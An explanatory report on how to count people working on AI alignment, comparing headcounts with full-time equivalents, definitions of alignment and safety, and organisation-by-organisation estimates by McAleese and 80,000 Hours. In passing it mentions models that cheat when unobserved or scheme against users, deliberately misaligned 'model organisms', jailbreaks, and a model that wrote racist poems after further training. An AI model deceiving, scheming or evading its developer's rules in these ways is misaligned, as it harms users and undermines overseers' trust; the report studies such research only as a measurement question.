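# How to Count the People Working on AI Alignment

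## What a headcount of alignment researchers measures

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. No government registers the people who do this work and no professional body licenses them, so anyone counting them has to estimate. Careful estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in the forum post *PSA*, wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts AI safety as a whole at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time jobs. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), writes of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. All three could be true, because they cover different work and use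 different units.

Philanthropic funders and career advisers use such counts to judge how neglected a problem is, reasoning that an extra person or dollar usually achieves more where few others are at work. For this purpose, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (Hilton, 2023) estimated that about 400 people (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000) worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction. Benjamin Hilton spent about two days on this estimate. A rougher one, which took three or four hours, had given 300, and Hilton thought the difference too small to change a decision, since a field of either size is highly neglected. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also gave only a rough magnitude when a reader asked for a breakdown by type of risk. Todd replied that newer commissioned estimates remained unpublished, but that the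 people working on misalignment numbered "thousands rather than tens of thousands".

Journalists and governments need more from the numbers than career advisers do, because they make comparisons. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and compared the companies' investment in safety roles with the money that goes into more powerful systems. Singapore convened an international meeting of scientists in May 2026 to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Checking whether one field keeps pace with another requires measuring both in the same way, and an error that a career adviser can ignore may change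 the answer.

### Provisional definitions

In this report, alignment means work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This is close to the practical definition in the Singapore Consensus, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The Singapore Consensus also warns that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one also mentions an AI's goals and values. Scientists still largely do not know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice researchers study behaviour.

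The definition is also provisional because, as *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues, people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as the properties it should end up with. Under the paper's most minimal concept, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Alignment work would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvement, and the count would grow enormously.

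AI safety is the broader field of preventing harm from AI. It includes alignment, evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), robustness (keeping a system reliable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and, in some counts, policy. Broad definitions differ on whether to include privacy. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes statistics on AI research, defines safety research as work to ensure that systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions, and it excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defines safety more widely, as any effort to reduce AI-related harms, and explicitly includes privacy. A specialist in privacy-preserving machine learning therefore counts as a safety researcher under the paper's definition but usually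 not under ETO's.

Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful or useful, and a single project can be both capabilities and safety work. A more accurate model is often more robust, yet ETO would ordinarily exclude a paper on improving accuracy in general because its link to safety is too indirect. If two people run the same experiment but only one does it for safety, a count by purpose includes that person and a count by content includes both. Hilton counted only time spent on work related to potentially existential risks, and a reader objected that many other researchers do work that is "technically indistinguishable".

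### People or working time

Official statisticians have been counting scientists for decades. Their standard handbook, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, recommends two measures. The headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to research and development. The full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the working time they actually spend on it, divided by the hours in a full-time job over the same period. By convention, no one can count as more than one FTE in a year, so the FTE total cannot exceed the headcount for the same group.

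Take an invented group of ten people who do some alignment research. Two give it all their working time, three give half and five give a tenth. The headcount is 10. The number of people who work on alignment full time is 2. For the FTE count, add up the shares:

(2 × 1) + (3 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.1) = 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4

The same group can therefore be counted as 10, 4 or 2 people, even when everyone agrees on what alignment is and no information is missing. The OECD recommends collecting both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) for this reason. Counting only people whose main job is research underestimates the effort, while counting everyone who spends any time on it overestimates it.

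Headcounts are unreliable when many people each contribute a little. The manual therefore recommends leaving anyone who spends less than 0.1 FTE a year on research (about 20 working days) out of both totals. The five occasional contributors in the example just qualify. If their share fell from 10% to 9%, all five would drop out, halving the headcount from 10 to 5 but reducing the FTE count only from 4 to 3.5. A field with many occasional contributors can thus appear to double or halve in size when the amount of work has hardly changed.

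FTE better measures how much work a field receives, while a headcount better describes who does it. Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026) accordingly gives the number of researchers in the European Union in FTE, but bases the share who are men, 65.7% in 2023, on a headcount. But calculating FTE requires knowing how people spend their time. A statistical office can ask employers, whereas those who count alignment researchers usually work from staff pages and published research, and guess how much of each person's time goes to alignment.

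### Which staff, and when

Research groups also employ people who are not researchers, and the OECD manual classes them separately as technicians and other supporting staff. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project count as researchers, and so do doctoral students engaged in research. An accountant who handles the budget of a single research team counts as supporting staff, but the general accounting department of a large enterprise does not count. If the same rule applied to alignment, the total would tend to include the office staff of a small alignment institute but exclude most of the people who support a safety team inside a large AI company, because they work in shared departments.

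Hilton estimated that about 400 people were in direct work and roughly another 800 were in complementary roles, so the field has about 400 members or 1,200, depending on whether complementary roles count. The larger figure is very uncertain because the 90% interval for complementary staff ran from 2 to 2,357. Hilton left out people who were still building skills for a future job in the field, and engineers whose systems might serve safety research but had another main purpose.

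A headcount also depends on whether it covers a single date or a period. A stock is the number of people at work on a given date, and a flow is the number who arrive or leave over a period. The OECD lists three ways to report a yearly headcount: the number on one date, the average over the year, or everyone who took part at any point. It prefers the first because the last is prone to double counting. Suppose one of the half-time researchers in the group of ten leaves at the end of June and a replacement starts the next day. The group still has ten members on 31 December and an FTE count of 4, but eleven people have worked in it that year.

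Job advertisements roughly measure how many people employers hire over a period, not how many they employ. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found 331,445 postings for AI development jobs in the United States in 2025, and separately estimated that about 519,000 people held such jobs in March 2026. The postings equal almost two thirds of that workforce, but they can't be read as a count of new hires because employers repost vacancies and fail to fill some of them. Many of the people they do hire replace others who have left, so the workforce grows by less than the number of hires.

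Some alignment work is never made public. A reply to *PSA* pointed out that staff who make commercial models more honest learn a good deal about how to supervise AI systems but do not publish it. A literature search would miss these people, and a staff list might name them without showing what they do. Public sources therefore probably undercount alignment work at companies more than at universities, where researchers have to publish to advance.

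### Ratios

A ratio of workforces, such as the often repeated figure of 300 capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, compares an alignment or safety count with a capabilities or total AI count. Every choice described so far applies to both counts.

Suppose the employer of the ten alignment researchers also has 100 people working full time on capabilities. The ratio of capabilities staff to alignment researchers is 10 to 1 by headcount, 25 to 1 by FTE and 50 to 1 if only full-time people count. Each ratio applies the same rule to both groups, but the results differ by a factor of five because part-time work is common only among the alignment researchers. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 capabilities staff are support staff. The 25 to 1 ratio included them, although the alignment side contained only researchers. Counting only researchers on both sides gives 60 FTE to 4, or 15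 to 1.

Mismatches of this second kind are errors, and they are more likely with large denominators. CSET warns that most methods for sizing the AI workforce combine people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and workers whose tasks AI may change. A denominator that includes accountants who use a chatbot will make any research field look tiny. CSET's own count covers only people who build AI systems, and it is substantially smaller than earlier counts.

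### Errors in both directions

A headcount overcounts when it includes people who do not belong to the group or counts someone twice, and undercounts when it leaves out people who do belong. A single count usually does both. Precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, separate these errors. Precision is the share of the items a search selects that belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the search finds.

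Say that a search of staff pages for the group of ten returns eight names. Six are members of the group and two are not, and four members never appear. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The total of eight looks respectably close to ten, but only because the two wrong names make up for some of the four missing ones. Provided nobody appears twice, the true number follows from

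true number = number found × precision ÷ recall

which here gives 8 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 10. A count can even be exactly right while many of the names on it are wrong, if precision and recall happen to be equal.

Precision is much easier to check than recall because it takes only a sample of what the search found, while recall requires knowledge of what the search missed. ETO built its classifier, a program that sorts papers into categories, from simple labelling rules, and kept only the rules that reached at least 74% precision on a development set. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* searched selected conferences and libraries for any paper with a word such as "alignment", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. People then read the abstracts and removed papers that did not fit. This screening raises precision but cannot recover relevant papers whose titles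 and abstracts contained none of the words.

Counts of alignment researchers rarely come with either figure, so their errors have to be judged from the method. None of the usual methods observes alignment researchers as such. Each observes something else, and the remaining distance to people is a matter of inference:

| Method | What it observes directly | What must be inferred to reach people |
|---|---|---|
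| Lists of organisations | Organisations and their stated purpose | Staff numbers, the share of time spent on alignment, and researchers based elsewhere |
| Staff counts inside AI companies | Named teams, staff pages, company statements | Who on a team does alignment work, and who does it outside the team |
| Job postings and employee profiles | Job titles and descriptions | Whether anyone filled the post, what the holder actually does, and who has no profile |
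| Keyword, classifier and citation searches | Papers, their wording and their references | Which authors work in the field regularly, and who works without publishing |
| Surveys | Answers | The work of people who did not reply or whom nobody asked |

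## Which work counts as alignment

Counting alignment researchers requires deciding whose work is alignment. In June 2026, several people who know the field well argued about this on the forum LessWrong. Two could name only a few small groups, while another put the number at a few hundred people.

### The exchange of June 2026

Nguyen and Barnett wrote *PSA* after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI. They answered that most of it was not, and listed the people they knew of who were. The list, which ended with two question marks, named the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that pursues a line of research started by Paul Christiano; "probably" Sequent, a nonprofit that had launched that week and is now called Resolution; parts of Google DeepMind; and scattered people at universities or working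 independently.

They described most other safety work as indirect, including capability evaluations, policy, demonstrations, and control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned system could cause. They were less sure about research into misalignment itself, which "maybe should partially count", and they allowed that making today's models behave well might also help with more ambitious alignment.

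The two later added a note calling their original title "unnecessarily provocative". The present title covers only people "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They also conceded that it is debatable whether a lot of work counts. They had no firm view on which work should count, but they left the list unchanged because their main point did not depend on it. They did not mean it as criticism, since both work in AI safety and, by their own account, neither works on alignment.

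The figure of a few hundred comes from a long reply that another reader attributed to Christiano. Its author would count research on supervising systems that are hard for people to check, on how trained behaviour such as honesty carries over to new situations, on the internal workings of models, and on provoking bad behaviour in tests. The reply called all of this "direct alignment work" and said "probably a few hundred people" did it. It gave no list or breakdown, so the number is an informed guess. But if the attribution is right, Christiano had little to gain from a broad definition, since the work he started was at the top of the narrow list.

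According to the reply, far more investment has gone into incremental improvements than into methods that would work at any level of capability, partly because more researchers now want to align slightly superhuman systems first and go on from there. Its author thought it a stretch to say this work is not alignment just because it might not scale. The author accepted some distinction between detecting misalignment and making systems more aligned, but called it "unnecessarily confrontational" to tell people who work on detection that they are not working on alignment. The author might even recommend building "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them) as the best way into the field.

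Other readers asked whether the list followed any consistent rule. One could not see why ARC's speculative research on the inner workings of models should count when similar research with current techniques did not. To this reader, any contact with today's leading models seemed to disqualify a person. Another questioned why Nguyen and Barnett had included some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. This reader objected that debate will not work at every level of capability and only produces a training signal, which is not enough for alignment without further assumptions.

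Very little of this disagreement was about facts. Some readers named groups that the list had missed, but mostly the two sides could have got different totals from the same staff directory. Steven Byrnes described the split behind such disputes in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), which appeared the same day. On one side are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI progress to end in a rogue superintelligence unless someone invents a breakthrough in alignment. On the other is almost everyone who works on or studies large language models, including some who are very worried. People who think a breakthrough is necessary will tend to count only those looking for one, so their headcount depends on their forecast of how AI will develop.

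### Five criteria

**Aim.** The most obvious test is what problem a project tries to solve. An outsider can often apply it, because papers and job descriptions usually state the problem. Its weakness is that one aim can serve another, more distant one. Nguyen and Barnett acknowledge that much of AI safety, and perhaps all of it, ultimately aims at a future in which superintelligent AI is aligned. Only the word "directly" keeps their list short, and they do not say how many steps away from that goal a project may be.

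Which work counts also depends on how the aim is worded. Nguyen and Barnett wrote of AI systems that are aligned with human values or follow human instructions. A reader pointed out that these can be quite different, and that ARC's techniques seem to require only that a model keeps to its specification, so a model that secretly had other goals but would never act on them would be acceptable. If alignment meant giving a system good values, even ARC's work might not count.

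**Method.** Replies to *PSA* complained that it seemed to count theory but not experiments on current models. A researcher's method is easy to observe, but it is a poor way to decide who counts. Resolution, which Nguyen and Barnett would probably include, plans to combine theory with experiments, on the grounds that each can expose false progress in the other. Its founders do criticise the AI companies' approach as "essentially reactive", meaning that it produces methods that work without showing when they will fail. They are objecting to the kind of assurance the experiments provide, and a theorist's toy model may provide no more.

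**Scale.** A stricter test is whether a technique would still work on systems far stronger than today's. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this matters because none of the companies' evidence comes from superintelligent systems, and trained behaviour can fail to carry over to a new domain. Around 2022 Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on poetry, its factual answers stayed inoffensive, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

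Other experts expect good behaviour to carry over more reliably. Irving recalled that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, held this view when the two discussed it in about 2018, and the long reply to *PSA* predicts that many of today's techniques and lessons will remain important. Nobody can settle this yet. Irving said that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely work at scale, so a count of people whose methods have passed the test would be zero. It is possible to count people whose methods are *meant* to pass it, but that would again be judging work by its aim.

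The count also depends on how capable an AI the techniques must work on. One reader distinguished techniques that should work on AI of any capability from techniques that only need to work on the first superintelligent systems. The lower standard may be enough if those systems then have time to work out how to align their successors, and many more people could claim to be working towards it.

**Intent.** A researcher's reasons can differ from the aim of the project. An engineer may improve a model's honesty because the job pays well, and someone worried about misalignment may join a capabilities team to gain experience. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a literature review, judged intent by what papers said, excluding those whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. This criterion can be checked, but authors can meet it by adding a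 sentence to the introduction. The review also warns against the stricter requirement that safety researchers be motivated by existential risk, since it would exclude people who are committed to safety for other reasons.

**Difference made.** Funders care most about whether the work changes anything, but counting people this way requires judging the value of every project. The forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* faced this problem in trying to credit universities with their share of progress. One commenter noticed that it listed nine relevant academic contributions over two decades, followed by two from a single year in the effective altruism community that seemed more important. Nobody has agreed on how to weigh such contributions against each other.

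Aim is the most practical of the five criteria for a headcount, because people with different forecasts can often agree on whether a project meets it. The data should record scale in a separate column, so that readers with stricter views can filter the projects themselves.

### Hard cases

The table applies three of the criteria to kinds of work that people often disagree about. It has no columns for intent or difference made because both vary from person to person within every row.

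| Work | Is the aim to make AI pursue what people intend? | Is the method mainly theoretical? | Is it meant for far stronger systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Interpretability | Sometimes, as a way to find misalignment | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Capability evaluations | No | No | No, though they track progress towards them |
| Oversight methods | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
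| Jailbreak defence | Yes for the developer, no for the attacker | No | Sometimes |
| Fairness | Only if the developer did not intend the bias | Mixed | Rarely |
| Policy | No, though a rule may require it | No | Sometimes |
| Operations | No, only through the organisation | No | Depends on the organisation |

**Training from human feedback** means that people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include a well-known paper on it in their review of safety research. It clearly counts as alignment if the test is the work's aim, but probably not if the test is whether the method scales, because people cannot reliably rate work they are unable to judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner raised this objection in the 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*.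 A count that excludes this training should use a narrower label than "alignment", because it leaves out the main alignment technique in use.

Another distinction is between research and routine work. A specialist who investigates why models learn to flatter their raters is doing research, but a colleague who runs the established procedure for the next product release may not be. One reader who replied to *PSA* was willing to exclude people who only adjust a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. But that reader was referring only to "endgame alignment" and saw nothing wrong with such work for current models.

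**Interpretability.** Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. The long reply to *PSA* counts this as direct alignment work. Stephen Casper, a policy researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, considers the most detailed form of it one of the least effective ways to pursue AI safety, according to *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026). But his criticism is about the work's value, and ineffective work can still count as alignment. Counting by aim would include projects that look for deception or cheating inside models and leave out those that explain a model's workings for some other reason.

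Capability evaluations, such as measuring whether a model can write malware, are safety work but not alignment because they do not address the model's goals. Tests of what a model *tends* to do are different. An evaluator who checks whether a model cheats when it thinks nobody is watching is measuring misalignment, and *PSA* expresses uncertainty about whether to exclude such people. Many evaluation teams run both kinds of test, so a team's name alone does not show whether its work counts as alignment.

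**Oversight methods.** Oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, often by having AI systems help. It meets the test of aim, and most of it is meant for stronger systems, though it is not yet known whether it will work on them. Irving described experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. Debaters could win with a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and researchers still have no good solution. A more basic problem is that current models become less accurate after a few rounds of debate. A count limited to proven methods would leave out the researchers working on these problems, which are central to alignment.

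**Jailbreak defence.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The phrase "what their developers or users intend" doesn't settle whether preventing this is alignment work, because a jailbroken model does what its user wants but not what its developer wants. If the developer's intentions take priority, the defence is alignment work. If alignment is about AI systems that go wrong on their own, it is closer to computer security. Either answer is defensible, but anyone counting has to choose one and apply it to every company.

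**Fairness.** Suppose a bank's lending model turns down more applicants from one ethnic group. If the bank never wanted this, the model is failing to do what its developer intended, and correcting it meets the test of aim. If the bank does not care, the model may be aligned with the bank and still cause harm, so correcting it is safety work but not alignment. The engineer's task could be identical in both cases. Broad definitions of safety cover both, but a literature search may still miss the work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for an inclusive view of the field, but their database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed a fairness paper that used none of them.

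People who work on policy and operations belong in a wider count of the safety workforce, on a separate line that readers can subtract. They aren't alignment researchers, because they aren't working out how to align a model, but some of them might make more difference than any single researcher. For example, someone might draft a regulation that could force every AI company to do more alignment research. Some support staff might matter as much, because some of the research couldn't happen without them. Resolution is hiring for operations and security as well as research, and expects that AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with organisations whose security is weak.

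### Work that serves both safety and capabilities

Training from human feedback fits the definitions of alignment and capabilities work equally well, because it makes a model do more of what its users want, which also makes the model a better product. Other research can come to fit both definitions later, when someone finds a new use for it. Resolution intends to publish openly by default but will first review its results for dual use, which would make little sense if alignment research had no other uses.

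Counting in full-time equivalents works when alignment work and other work take up separate hours, as they do for someone who spends Monday on oversight and the rest of the week making models faster. But an hour spent training a model from human feedback serves both alignment and capabilities, so whoever does the count has to choose a convention for classifying it.

The choice strongly affects ratios. Suppose a company has 500 researchers, of whom 20 do only alignment work, 450 do only capabilities work and 30 do work that is both.

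| Where the 30 go | Calculation | Capabilities researchers per alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities only | 480 ÷ 20 | 24 |
| Half to each side | 465 ÷ 35 | 13.3 |
| Both sides in full | 480 ÷ 50 | 9.6 |
| Alignment only | 450 ÷ 50 | 9 |

Counting the 30 people as capabilities staff increases that group by less than 7%, while counting them as alignment staff more than doubles the alignment group. Disputes over dual-purpose work therefore matter mostly for the alignment count, and someone can make the company's ratio look alarming or reassuring by choosing where to count these people.

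Whether one person can be counted on both sides of a ratio depends on what the ratio compares. If it compares alignment researchers with *all* AI researchers, alignment researchers belong on both sides because they are part of the whole. In the example, 50 of 500 researchers, or 10%, do at least some alignment work. But if the ratio is the number of capabilities researchers *for every* alignment researcher, most readers will assume the two groups are separate. Counting the 30 twice would then give the company 530 researchers when it employs 500. The clearest solution is to publish all three numbers (20, 30 and 450) so that readers can see how each way of counting changes the ratio.

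### One team under four definitions

An invented safety team at an AI company has 20 members, all of whom work full time on one kind of task. These four definitions run from narrowest to broadest:

- *Superintelligence alignment* covers only direct work on methods for aligning superintelligent AI, as in *PSA*.
- *Alignment* extends this to AI systems of any strength, including today's.
- *Technical AI safety* adds other technical work to prevent harm from AI. This is roughly the scope of the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition.
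- *AI safety workforce* adds policy and support staff.

| Task | Team members | Superintelligence alignment | Alignment | Technical AI safety | AI safety workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of overseeing superintelligent AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Debate experiments on current models | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training from human feedback | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interpretability, to detect deception | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
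| Jailbreak defence | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability evaluations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fairness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Operations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **1** | **9** | **15** | **20** |

The team has 1, 9, 15 or 20 members who count, depending on the definition alone.

Even within one definition, a single decision about what to include can change the count. Nguyen and Barnett included some debate work, so they might include the two people who run debate experiments, which would raise the narrowest count from 1 to 3. The alignment count would rise from 9 to 11 if jailbreak defence were treated as alignment with the developer's intentions, or fall to 6 if human-feedback training were classed as product development. The broadest count is the most stable because it has the fewest borderline cases, but it is the least informative about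 alignment.

If the company also employs 180 capabilities researchers, it has 180 of them for every person working on superintelligence alignment, 20 for every person in alignment, 12 for every person in technical safety and 9 for every member of the safety workforce. The last figure is too low for a fair comparison because only the safety count includes support staff. The figure of 20 is right only if the three people who train models from human feedback count as alignment staff. If the company's records list them under capabilities, the ratio becomes 183 to 6, or 30.5 to 1.

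## Counting organisation by organisation

The most often quoted totals for AI safety come from lists of organisations. The counter lists every organisation known to work on the subject, estimates the relevant FTE at each, and adds up the estimates. Anyone who also records when each organisation started can fit a growth curve.

Every row of such a list is an estimate of

relevant FTE = number of staff × share of their working time spent on AI safety

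Team pages and LinkedIn often give a fair idea of how many staff an organisation has, but the share who work on alignment is usually a guess. At a small institute that does nothing else, the share is close to 1 and the estimate is probably good. At a university centre or a large company, the estimate depends mostly on the guess.

### McAleese's two lists

Stephen McAleese has made two counts this way, three years apart. The earlier one, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), covered work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so it left out subjects such as bias and self-driving car safety. McAleese's sources, from most to least trusted, were web pages that named an organisation's researchers, people who worked there, author counts from safety publications, and LinkedIn's staff figures.

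The 22 technical rows added up to 277 FTE, and the 13 non-technical rows, mostly for policy and strategy, to 86. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100, so the quoted total of 400 is about 10% higher than the 363 in the tables. The largest technical row, "Other", had 80 people. McAleese compiled it by listing everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, in roughly the previous six months, then leaving out those who worked at the organisations already listed. The row included independent researchers, students and people on training programmes.

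McAleese also gave each technical row a lower and an upper bound, and these added up to 99 and 558. Adding the bounds assumes that every row is wrong in the same direction, which could happen if McAleese defined safety research too broadly or too narrowly throughout. If the errors in different rows were unrelated, many would cancel out, and the usual formula for independent errors gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. The right range is probably between the two, because some of the uncertainty is about the definition and some is about individual groups.

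For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published that September, McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to find organisations, then visited their websites. Each organisation's FTE figure was "an intuitive guess" based on its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The technical list had 604 FTE at 67 active organisations after McAleese merged a duplicate entry. The non-technical total was 500 FTE at 49 organisations, but the itemised table lists only 45 organisations and 489 FTE.

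Six organisations account for 210 FTE, more than a third of the technical total. They are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). Over half of the organisations in the count have five FTE or fewer, so getting one of them wrong has little effect on the total.

The list does not show how many of the 604 work on alignment. McAleese assigned each organisation to a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic are counted under interpretability and all 50 at the AI Security Institute under evaluations. Removing the rows for evaluations, AI security and forecasting leaves 478 FTE. But that also removes Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users, and keeps the jailbreak research in the "miscellaneous" category. The active groups that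 McAleese classed as theoretical research or "agent foundations", the abstract study of how goal-directed systems reason, total only 12 FTE. That fits with how few groups Nguyen and Barnett could name in *PSA*.

### How 80,000 Hours reached 400

Hilton published the 80,000 Hours estimate of 400 people in January 2023, a few months after McAleese's first count. It combines three estimates. The first started from AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field. For the second, Hilton adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science, and added relevant academics in other subjects. The third was McAleese's count with a few organisations reclassified.

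| Starting point | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| **Geometric mean** | **312** | **107** |

For the geometric mean, multiply the three figures and take the cube root. The technical figure is therefore

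∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

Adding 107 for governance and strategy gives 419, which Hilton reported as around 400. An ordinary average would have given about 458. The geometric mean suits estimates that could be too high or too low by the same factor, and a single very high figure affects it less. Hilton made a similar assumption when combining the intervals.

The estimate that made the most allowance for academics is three times the AI Watch figure on the technical side, so the choice of how many university researchers to include affected the total more than any staff page did. Hilton pointed out that AI Watch could be too low because it may lack some organisations, or too high because it may count some people twice or still list people who have left. McAleese's count is one of the three inputs, so the agreement between the two totals of about 400 is weaker evidence than it looks.

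The estimate of a further 800 or so people in complementary roles uses data from AI Watch alone. Hilton took the organisations with enough data, calculated the average ratio of all staff to researchers, and applied it to the whole field. The ratio varied a lot between organisations, which helps explain the very wide interval around the estimate.

### What 80,000 Hours says now

80,000 Hours cites McAleese's 1,100 in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* but thinks it may be an undercount, because it covers only organisations that explicitly "brand themselves" as working on AI safety. This isn't quite accurate, since McAleese's non-technical list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which study the effects of AI on society much more broadly. But the list does leave out people who do safety research at places with some other purpose.

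80,000 Hours gives no list or calculation for its figure of a few thousand people. That figure includes people working on risks other than misalignment, so dividing it by Hilton's 400 would not show how fast the field has grown.

The 1,100 can be checked against another 80,000 Hours page, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started in 2021, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the whole field had only 1,100 full-time jobs, BlueDot alumni would have to hold about nine in ten of them. That is hard to believe, because many people in the field started work before BlueDot existed. The field has probably grown since September 2025, but hardly enough to explain this. Either McAleese missed a lot of people or many of the alumni have jobs that McAleese would not have counted, and probably both.

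Counting trainees could change the total nearly as much. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If the average fellowship lasted three months, they would contribute 500 FTE over the year, not far below McAleese's technical total. Hilton left trainees out. McAleese's "Other" row in 2022 included people on training programmes. The 2025 list instead has rows for the programmes themselves, such as 20 FTE for MATS, one of the largest programmes.

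### What readers corrected

McAleese posted both counts on forums that many people in the field read, and some of them corrected the rows for their own employers.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley objected that the 2025 post really estimated how many people work *at AI safety organisations*. Many academics do safety research without using the label, and the researcher expected them to outnumber the staff of safety organisations who don't do safety research. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who works on language models and spends part of the week on new alignment methods, but would not appear in the count. The gap may be large, given that 804 of the 954 safety papers in one 2026 collection had no tracked safety organisation or funder behind them.

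The same reader put CHAI itself at about 18 technical FTE, compared with 10 in McAleese's table. In 2022 McAleese had estimated 30, then reduced that to 25 after comments. Nobody suggested that CHAI had lost more than half its researchers in three years. The figures differ mainly because a centre with many affiliates and students has no obvious staff count.

Broad institutes caused errors in the other direction. The 2025 table lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTE. A reader who worked there said that it covers a wide range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, which would be about 6 FTE. McAleese accepted that the figure could come down. In 2022, McAleese had initially given the centre 10 FTE, and readers argued it down to 4. Comparing the two tables would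 therefore suggest that the centre's safety staff had grown sixfold.

Both lists have trouble counting companies. The itemised non-technical table has 10 FTE each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but no row for Anthropic. When a reader complained, McAleese promised to add more companies. For the technical list, McAleese counted teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and got only 90 FTE for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. One reader thought Google DeepMind alone had more than 40. McAleese replied that the figures could be too low, since many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

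Readers also named organisations that were missing, particularly in China. The technical table has only one Chinese group, at Peking University, whose 10 FTE are less than 2% of the total. A search in English is unlikely to find all the others.

These corrections suggest that the technical total is too low. The non-technical total is harder to judge because overcounts at broad institutes may offset missing organisations.

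### Giving old organisations their present size

To draw a growth curve, McAleese needed the organisations' sizes in earlier years, but had only their 2025 sizes and founding dates. The 2025 analysis therefore uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety FTE on the 2025 list, so the model includes 30 people working on safety there in 2010.

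A reader who had been in the field in 2015 noticed that the figure for that year was too high, and remembered at most 30 people. McAleese agreed and suggested it might be more realistic to assume that each organisation starts with one person and grows steadily. McAleese had used a similar model in 2022.

The next table applies both assumptions to the 2025 technical list. The last column gives other estimates for comparison, though they do not all use the same definition. The 2015 figure is the reader's recollection, the 2022 figure is McAleese's count, and the rest are from McAleese's 2022 survey of earlier estimates.

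| Year | Present size since founding | Steady growth from one person | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30 |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | About 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | About 50 |
| 2021 | 264 | 104 | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 277 |

Up to 2021, the steady-growth model produces totals much closer to the other estimates. Its total for 2022 is well below McAleese's count, partly because some organisations hire most of their staff almost at once. The model puts the staff of Redwood Research, founded in 2021, at about 3 people in 2022, when McAleese counted 12. McAleese had warned that the model would fail for organisations that expand quickly and then stop.

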